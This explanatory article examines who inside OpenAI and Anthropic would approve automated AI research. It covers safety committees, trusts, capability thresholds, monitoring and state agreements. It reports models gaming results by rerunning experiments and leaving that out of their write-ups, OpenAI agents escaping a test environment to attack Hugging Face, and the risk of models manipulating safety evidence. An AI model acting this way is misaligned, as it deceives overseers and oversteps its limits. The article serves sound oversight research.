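# Internal safety committees and trusts at AI developers as approvers of automated AI research

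## Automated AI research and the bodies that might approve it

Automated AI research is research and engineering on new AI models that is largely done by AI models. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both use their models this way to build the next ones. Some scientists, and to a degree the developers, want limits on the practice. Most of the proposed limits would allow work that humans approve, so it matters who those humans are. Inside the two companies, the most likely approvers are a board committee at OpenAI, and a trust and an executive officer at Anthropic.

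### From writing code to running experiments

Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how AI has changed work at the company. Until 2023, staff wrote code and documents by hand. Then chatbots began producing short snippets, which staff copied into their editors. From 2025, coding agents, which are models that use software tools as well as answer questions, wrote and edited whole files. Agents now run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage on Anthropic's chart, which has no date, models design and train their successors without human involvement. Developers call this recursive self-improvement.

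The last two stages are far apart. Models are already very good at carrying out experiments that a researcher has specified. With each release, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

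Agents can also choose the experiments. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared results. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

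Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, has a finer scale. It split the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. AI plays no part at level 0 and assists or collaborates at levels 1 to 3. At level 4 a model completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement. The scale rates individual tasks, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in a September 2026 note against reading more into it. A model that reaches level 5 on a task is still some way from building its own successor, because someone has to join the tasks together. Narayanan expects people to keep doing that joining work, which is hard to write down as a task.

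### How far it has gone

Code is the easiest part of AI research to count, but it is a poor measure of the whole. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Infobae reported in October that the company's securities filing put the September share above 90%. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks that figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as compact as the old, but others at METR disagree.

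Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and ran none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic published these figures in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

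According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic based the 26% figure on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how the company performs the tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Lenient grading could not easily explain a rise of that size in six months, provided the grader stayed the same. The 26% figure itself merits less trust because Anthropic picked the sample and its own models gathered and graded the evidence. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators, outside assessors with staff-like access, verify such numbers.

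Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed some 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included in the comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so readers cannot settle the matter for themselves.

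Epoch AI's October 2026 test points the other way. The group gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training run (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, did better but still fell short of the human technique.

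Both models also inflated their results by rerunning near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models in METR's latest round of tests had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, based on two case studies, also distinguishes tasks with a checkable answer from research without one.

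None of this contradicts Anthropic's figures. Models excel when someone has set the goal and the scoring in advance, and do much worse at deciding what is worth trying. Nobody knows how long that will last. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and compared the researcher's next step with Claude's. A Claude judge rated Claude's choice better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The sample favours Claude because it contains only human missteps, but the trend is upward, and Owen and Bye also call progress exceptionally fast.

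### Why human approval became the dividing line

If AI already contributes to nine tenths of the research at a leading developer, a ban on AI help would stop nearly all of it. Proposals therefore tend to require human control instead. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2026, in a passage that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend on human control and informed democratic choice.

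Narayanan makes the best argument for this approach, which is that the human bottleneck in research is good because it keeps people in a position to understand and redirect the work. People do not need to check every task as long as the process has enough points where they can step in. Narayanan argues that the danger begins when the loop closes and those points disappear, and thinks that regulating closed loops would be easier than limiting computing power or defining superintelligence.

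The exemption is weak because it depends on what counts as approval. The first company to automate its research stands to gain a decisive advantage, and Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* concludes that developers therefore have strong incentives to remove people from the research process. They can do so while still having a person formally sign off on the research.

Agents also take too many steps for people to approve each one, though people can approve projects and the conditions under which they run. Soni (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 30,000 agents were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Automated monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 actions. Other monitors review finished work and flag some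 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person, according to IT之家.

People inside the company are best placed to approve automated AI research, at least for now. The experiments run on confidential systems, often months before any product exists, and outsiders see them only by invitation. METR had access to Anthropic because Anthropic granted it, and the company kept the right to redact non-public information. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic argues that third parties should ultimately judge whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. Until such third parties exist and have the authority to insist on doing so, only the developer's own people have both standing access and some formal power to refuse.

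### The bodies in question

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people their business affects. This duty allows directors to put safety ahead of earnings, but it does not make anyone responsible for approving experiments.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the layers of oversight bodies at OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of the commercial company and appoints and removes all its directors. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, oversees safety and can require the company to hold back a model even if it meets the company's safety thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, assesses risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's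 policy on dangerous capabilities. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate then decides.

Anthropic has no close counterpart to OpenAI's committee. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, who supervise management. The founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which gives them control of the other three seats. The responsible scaling officer, whose job is to carry out the Responsible Scaling Policy, is part of management.

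### A test case and four tests

Suppose a company wants its best model to run the training experiments for the next one. The model would choose and launch the experiments, judge the results and decide what to try next, without a human reviewing each step. The company plans no release, so the model would work only in-house, which the industry calls internal use. Anthropic's agents did something similar in April 2026 on a small, self-contained problem, whereas this model would work on its company's main line of models.

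Whether anyone would have to approve depends on whether the decision falls within a body's scope. OpenAI's committee has explicit authority to halt releases, but this case involves no release, so something else would have to bring the decision to the committee. One possible trigger is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company's safety policy calls for extra safeguards or analysis. People can disagree about whether a model has reached one. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

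*Power* means that the body can refuse over the chief executive's objection. A group whose advice the chief executive may set aside does not have it, no matter how often the chief executive follows the advice. Even a legal right to refuse may not be enough. OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. A later independent review found that safety was not the cause of that dispute, but a board that blocked a valuable training project would face pressure from much the same employees and investors.

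An approver also needs *independence*, meaning that the people affected by its decision do not choose, pay or remove it. In the test case, those people include the chief executive, the founders, the investors and every employee with shares, all of whom gain if the next model arrives sooner. A trustee who owns no stock may still owe the seat to a founder, and a nonprofit's director may also sit on the board of the business that the nonprofit is supposed to restrain.

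The last requirement, *knowledge*, tends to work against independence, since the people who understand an experiment best are usually the ones who want to run it. The body must learn enough, and learn it early enough to change the outcome. A committee that met quarterly would have met two or three times while the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic went from under 1% to 26%. Models will also write more and more of what such a committee reads. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy, which says that because AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might also be able to manipulate the evidence, the analysis should meet very high standards of proof. In a mild case of the problem from Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's write-up was not strictly untrue, but a committee that read only the write-up would have believed that a training method worked when it did not.

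## When the companies' own rules call for a decision

A committee can refuse only what comes before it, and at OpenAI and Anthropic a voluntary safety policy largely determines what does. Each policy contains a capability threshold for automated AI research. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that all three policies should become mandatory and be enforced by auditors, government agencies and international bodies (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). For now, each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them, and can change them.

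### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has a High and a Critical threshold. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, which by then no longer fitted the systems the company was building. In November OpenAI was still grading new models as High or Critical.

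A model reaches High for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls. This response is weaker than the one for cybersecurity, where a High model also needs safeguards against misalignment (behaviour its makers did not intend) before OpenAI uses it in-house on a large scale. The self-improvement guidelines have no such condition, even though a model that speeds up AI research does that work inside the company. The framework partly closes this gap by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response whenever a model is High or Critical in any category.

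OpenAI's Critical level means fully automated AI research. OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is a research agent that outperforms human scientists. The other is a generation of model improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. If OpenAI reaches this level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

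A company can have "specified" safeguards just by writing them down. OpenAI also commits to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a document alone would not be enough. However, OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

The same halt rule applies to cybersecurity, where OpenAI has already had to face it. In July 2026, after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model then in development, might have Critical cyber abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put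 its largest planned run on hold. It also stopped many Astra workloads until staff could move them to more secure systems, but let those that already met the new requirements continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and the company began releasing the model within days.

So "halt" meant a partial pause, and less than a month passed between the first formal suspicion and release. If OpenAI treated self-improvement the same way, reaching Critical would slow automated research for a few weeks, after which it would resume under tighter controls. But safeguards for self-improvement may take longer to find. According to Kahn, OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it aims by March 2028 to have an automated AI researcher that can set its own research questions.

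*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test of sustained speed would react too late. It calculates that at five times the normal pace for several months, about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the rule applied. That figure implies a wait of roughly seven months. If "several" means three, the total is fifteen months' worth, and the post also criticizes the framework for allowing both readings. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, passes two months, as measured by an independent body. This would be a clearer trigger, but it relies on tasks with checkable answers, and models are weakest at research that has none.

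### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's policy changes more often. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was the fifth version in under five months. The policy's threshold for automated research formally extends to fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research. Either of two findings, based on quite different measures, would cross the threshold.

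The replacement test is met if Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion. The requirement to do all the work is stricter than the cost limit, because a company could automate almost all its research and still need a few dozen people to connect the pieces, which is the work Narayanan expects people to keep longest.

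To meet Anthropic's acceleration test, AI progress must have doubled in speed, automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration if it continues. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Growth from more staff or more computing power does not count.

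Anthropic narrowed this test in July. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI, but AI keeps it steady. Research would then be moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and Anthropic reasons that progress in this case would most likely stay steady. That reasoning is sound for that purpose, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to when people should approve automated research, because a company could come to depend on its models for half its progress without ever crossing it.

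### From nine-fold to eighty-one-fold

Anthropic illustrates a doubling in the rate of progress with a calculation. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and finds methods that make each unit of it three times as productive. Models then improve as if computing power had grown 3 × 3 = 9 times, and two normal years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, so the yearly gain becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold.

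The example is more demanding than it looks, because doubling the overall rate by research alone would require automation to triple the rate at which researchers improve methods. AI models can find better methods faster than anyone can build data centres. If computing power still only triples in the year, better methods have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain, which is three normal years of improvement in methods (3 × 3 × 3).

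This is why Anthropic distinguishes a doubling of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity. Twice the research effort rarely brings twice the progress, because experiments compete for the same computers and researchers pursue the easier ideas first. If the pace at which methods improve rises with the square root of research effort, doubling the effort speeds up that improvement by about 1.4 times. The yearly gain from methods then rises from 3-fold to 4.7-fold, and the total yearly gain reaches about 14-fold. Reaching 81-fold would take nine times the effort. The square root is only an illustration, and the threshold would be nearer if models also ran experiments with less computing power. Still, a developer whose researchers had become twice as productive, as Kwa estimates they have, could be far from the threshold.

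Version 3.0 of Anthropic's rules referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either kind of doubling. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress in what models can do.

### What crossing the line sets off

Crossing the Critical threshold at OpenAI leads, at least on paper, to a halt, while crossing the threshold at Anthropic leads mainly to more analysis and disclosure. Anthropic says it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for trouble, run ambitious security projects, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results in its Risk Reports. It adds that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Its firmest duty is to have at least one external reviewer examine the private version of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold, if the public version omits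 so much that an outside researcher could not judge the report's conclusions.

Anthropic recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, including controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff may use models, but it does not promise to adopt them alone. A version of its policy in force until February 2026 included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Under the current text, Anthropic must delay development only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety and Anthropic has yet to match them. Clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find with OpenAI so close behind, and evidence about every rival's safety measures would be even harder to find.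 Anthropic may still choose to pause in other circumstances.

### What the companies have found

In its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as below that threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited OpenAI with admitting this but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI described Astra as the first model at this level that it was deploying *externally*, which leaves open whether an in-house model, the kind that would matter for automated research, had reached High earlier.

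OpenAI's usage figures from mid-August, reported by Kahn, show that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday and that the median researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents. By quantity, each researcher already had more than one assistant, but more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A mid-career engineer is a higher standard, and by OpenAI's ratings GPT-6.2 Astra met it about three months later.

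Outsiders have had little part in these ratings. According to the LessWrong post, the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, lists external evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement.

Anthropic made its clearest public finding on 10 February 2026, under its previous policy. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In the same announcement, Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because it did not want to rely on those assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, the kind of analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

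Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the entry-level threshold. A new threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings serves some of the same purpose. In the near term it chiefly concerns models that AI companies use extensively themselves. It applies to models that could plausibly do irreversible damage, and the policy calls for an argument that they will not. A separate threshold covers how much of the research a model does, and the next one is now much more distant, at full replacement of researchers or doubled progress. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier and more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

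Anthropic may soon be close to the new threshold, which is a doubling in the pace of progress across all abilities. METR's autumn study found something very similar, tentatively attributing most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI. However, its estimates vary widely with the analysis, and Anthropic's test is broader because it covers all abilities. The best outside evidence cannot distinguish a doubling from a modest speed-up, so whoever applies the threshold will have to make a judgement, and Anthropic gives that responsibility to its own executives.

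### Who would have to decide, and when

Suppose again that a company wants its best model to choose, launch and judge the training experiments for the next one, with no release planned. OpenAI's framework does reach this case if the model is new. OpenAI applies it to significant agents that it deploys only internally, provided that they substantially advance the frontier. Staff would run a set of automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, and management would decide on the group's recommendation before the work began. (A separate compliance document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to in-house models only in some cases.)

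The outcome is less certain if the company already uses the model. GPT-6.2 Astra has already been rated, so giving it a bigger job would require a new assessment only if OpenAI's deployment of it changed significantly enough to make the existing reports out of date. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting users fine-tune a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases, but only if someone raises them. If a team let Astra run one experiment in June, ten in July and most of the programme by September, no single week would look like a new deployment. The next compulsory stop would be the Critical threshold, and its test of sustained speed could be met only after months of very fast progress.

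At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. The policy does not define which decisions are relevant, so it is unclear whether the officer would have to approve the project. The test case comes up explicitly only in the rules on reporting, where Anthropic commits to covering in its Risk Reports any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

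Those reports come out every three to six months. If Anthropic determines between reports that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination after the model starts work. Each regular report can describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model that began work just after that date could go undescribed for about seven months unless the company made that determination sooner.

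"Fully autonomous" is also a high bar. By Anthropic's own grading, Claude did none of the company's research that way in August, so the clause would not yet have applied. When it does apply, the next Risk Report must discuss how Anthropic decided to use the model and whether the decision still looks reasonable. That review is useful for accountability, but it is not approval, because the decision has already been made.

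Both companies' policies now cover some in-house use of models, so the common criticism that they govern release while the risky research happens earlier is less accurate than it was a few years ago. But a decision still needs an event to prompt it, such as a new model, a new rating or a report falling due, and automation can advance without one when staff hand over more work to a model they already have. The thresholds also measure what a model can do, whereas human approval of automated research concerns what a company lets it do. Measuring ability is defensible if the tests are right, because a company can test a model before anything goes wrong, while permissions are spread over thousands of small choices.

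This summer, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that attacked Hugging Face. The model was unreleased and under test. According to Constantin, Pachocki attributed the gap to OpenAI underestimating what the model could do. The company had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, in-house deployments and frontier training runs, and had not extended it to every run in which a model could use tools.

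An older Anthropic rule came closer to tracking research as it happens. From October 2024, the company had to comprehensively reassess its models whenever their effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more hardware, had grown fourfold, or after six months' worth of accumulated improvements to a trained model. The fourfold rule requires more frequent assessments as research speeds up, about every seven and a half months at a 9-fold yearly gain and about every four months at 81-fold. The present schedule of a report every three to six months does not change with the speed of research.

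OpenAI has since moved towards supervising the work itself. Since August it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models of Sol's level or above use tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the test case, these teams would be the people most certain to face a decision, but they would decide only whether to interrupt a project, not whether it should have started.

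OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, goes further by arguing that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would be modeled on the safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, which is used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would codify it at the time. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November with safeguards for each stage, starting with sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, during research. The documentation requirement would put a human decision before each large run continued, even if a model had designed the run, but would leave the many smaller experiments in between to the monitors.

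## Who decides at OpenAI

When the rules call for a decision at OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes it. Staff gather the evidence, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. The Safety and Security Committee, or the nonprofit board it belongs to, can then overrule the decision.

### From test results to a decision

The procedure is in an appendix to the Preparedness Framework. Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a capability threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how it could plausibly cause severe harm, what protects against each possibility and how much risk remains. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

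In August 2026 a dispute broke out over who on the staff does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in late July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects. Automated research is harder to divide this way, because a model that runs experiments on OpenAI's own computers might both speed up research and find a way out of its test environment. Someone therefore has to consider both abilities together.

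The Safety Advisory Group, whose members lead different parts of the company, does much of that job. It judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can ask for deeper testing first. It then assesses whether the safeguards are good enough, taking into account the danger that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence or propose safer conditions. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

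The group is well informed but cannot refuse anything. Management can reject its advice or decide without it, and the framework expressly denies it the ability to "filibuster". The group is not independent either, because Altman or his delegate appoints its members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so one who kept recommending delay could lose the seat within a year. OpenAI has undertaken to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. A chief executive who overrode the group would therefore run some risk of his own staff finding out.

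Altman or his delegate then makes the final decision, which includes accepting any remaining risk. Proposed changes to the framework go through the same steps, so the same person has the last word on those too. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised that the Safety and Security Committee would approve a new, unified framework for model launches, but the April 2025 procedure for changing the Preparedness Framework has no such step. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, the committee receives material changes "for oversight". That document also says a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" once the risk is acceptable. For who approves, it refers back to the appendix, which gives the decision to the chief executive.

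### What the August rewrite changed

OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework did not change who decides. The new measures concerned safeguards, such as stricter isolation for risky work, wider monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI also said it intended to involve outside organisations as the new approach develops, but it did not give them a say in decisions.

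OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms is the closest thing to a new decision right. Staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can show that a serious alarm is false. This puts the burden on those who want to continue, whereas elsewhere in OpenAI's published procedure, work on a model below the Critical level continues unless someone with authority stops it. The rule applies only to emergencies, and OpenAI has not said who may restart the work.

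The rewritten framework was slow to appear. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and on 19 November Stokel-Walker was still describing the old procedure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out in September that the April 2025 text was already out of date. The text predates OpenAI's division into a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation, and it does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In it, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it released Astra, its first such model, under the old version.

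### Two agreements with state officials

According to OpenAI (2024), its board formed the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. That September, Altman left the committee, Zico Kolter became chair, and the committee gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The directors set out the committee's powers in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

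A board can normally take back a power it gives to its own committee. Two attorneys general made that harder at OpenAI in October 2025, when the company needed them not to object to its plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, reached agreements with OpenAI that made the safety committee's authority a promise to their states. Kolter said at the time that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*.

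Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, not the commercial company. It can require "mitigation measures", up to stopping a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee can therefore act because it disagrees with management about the risk, without having to show that management broke a rule.

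OpenAI also agreed that the Foundation and the commercial company would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The company had to send this contract to the attorney general but has not made it public. On safety and security issues, the committee's members and the commercial company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the financial interests of shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have to balance the two.

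The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments, with almost identical wording on halting a release. Jennings made them a condition of not objecting to the recapitalization, and described the committee as "a critical decision maker" on safety and security.

California's memorandum ends only if the attorney general and the nonprofit agree in writing. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes between them, so the state can take OpenAI to court, but the memorandum does not give employees or members of the public that right. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings has said that her office is not shy about going to court, a remark that Not For Private Gain quoted approvingly.

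Enforcement depends on the officials knowing that something is wrong. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior members of the commercial company must be available every quarter. The memorandum does not schedule any meetings with the safety committee.

The parties could presumably renegotiate the memorandum by mutual consent, and a later attorney general might be more willing to do so. OpenAI can also change the committee's authority without renegotiating. It must give California advance notice of any material change, but it does not need the state's consent. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for these changes, though it requires 21 days' notice for a change of control or of the commercial company's mission. If the Foundation's directors abolished the committee's power to halt releases, they would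 break the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it, and the state would have a strong case. The state would find it much harder to challenge a narrower definition of "safety and security".

The Foundation's control could also end. It comes from a special class of shares in the commercial company, and under the memorandum the Foundation's directors decide whether to give those shares up.

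### Five members and two boards

The committee had four members in November 2025 and gained a fifth, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. Kolter directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies the safety and robustness of AI models. The others named in 2024 were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder and chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command. Some of these three may have left since. OpenAI did not mention pay when it announced the members in 2024, nor did the Foundation when it appointed the fifth.

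Paul Christiano, a member of the safety committee, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Christiano has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Few companies would give someone with that view a seat on their safety committee. His knowledge of how OpenAI trains models should also help the committee judge automated research, with which its lawyer and general have less experience.

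Kolter and Christiano are the only OpenAI Foundation directors who are not also directors of the commercial company, which bears on their independence. Both may attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described Christiano as joining both boards, but the Foundation appointed him to its own board and made him a non-voting observer on the other. Before his appointment, Kolter was the only Foundation director not on both boards. Those who sit on both include Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both, and, unless the membership has changed, three of the committee's five members.

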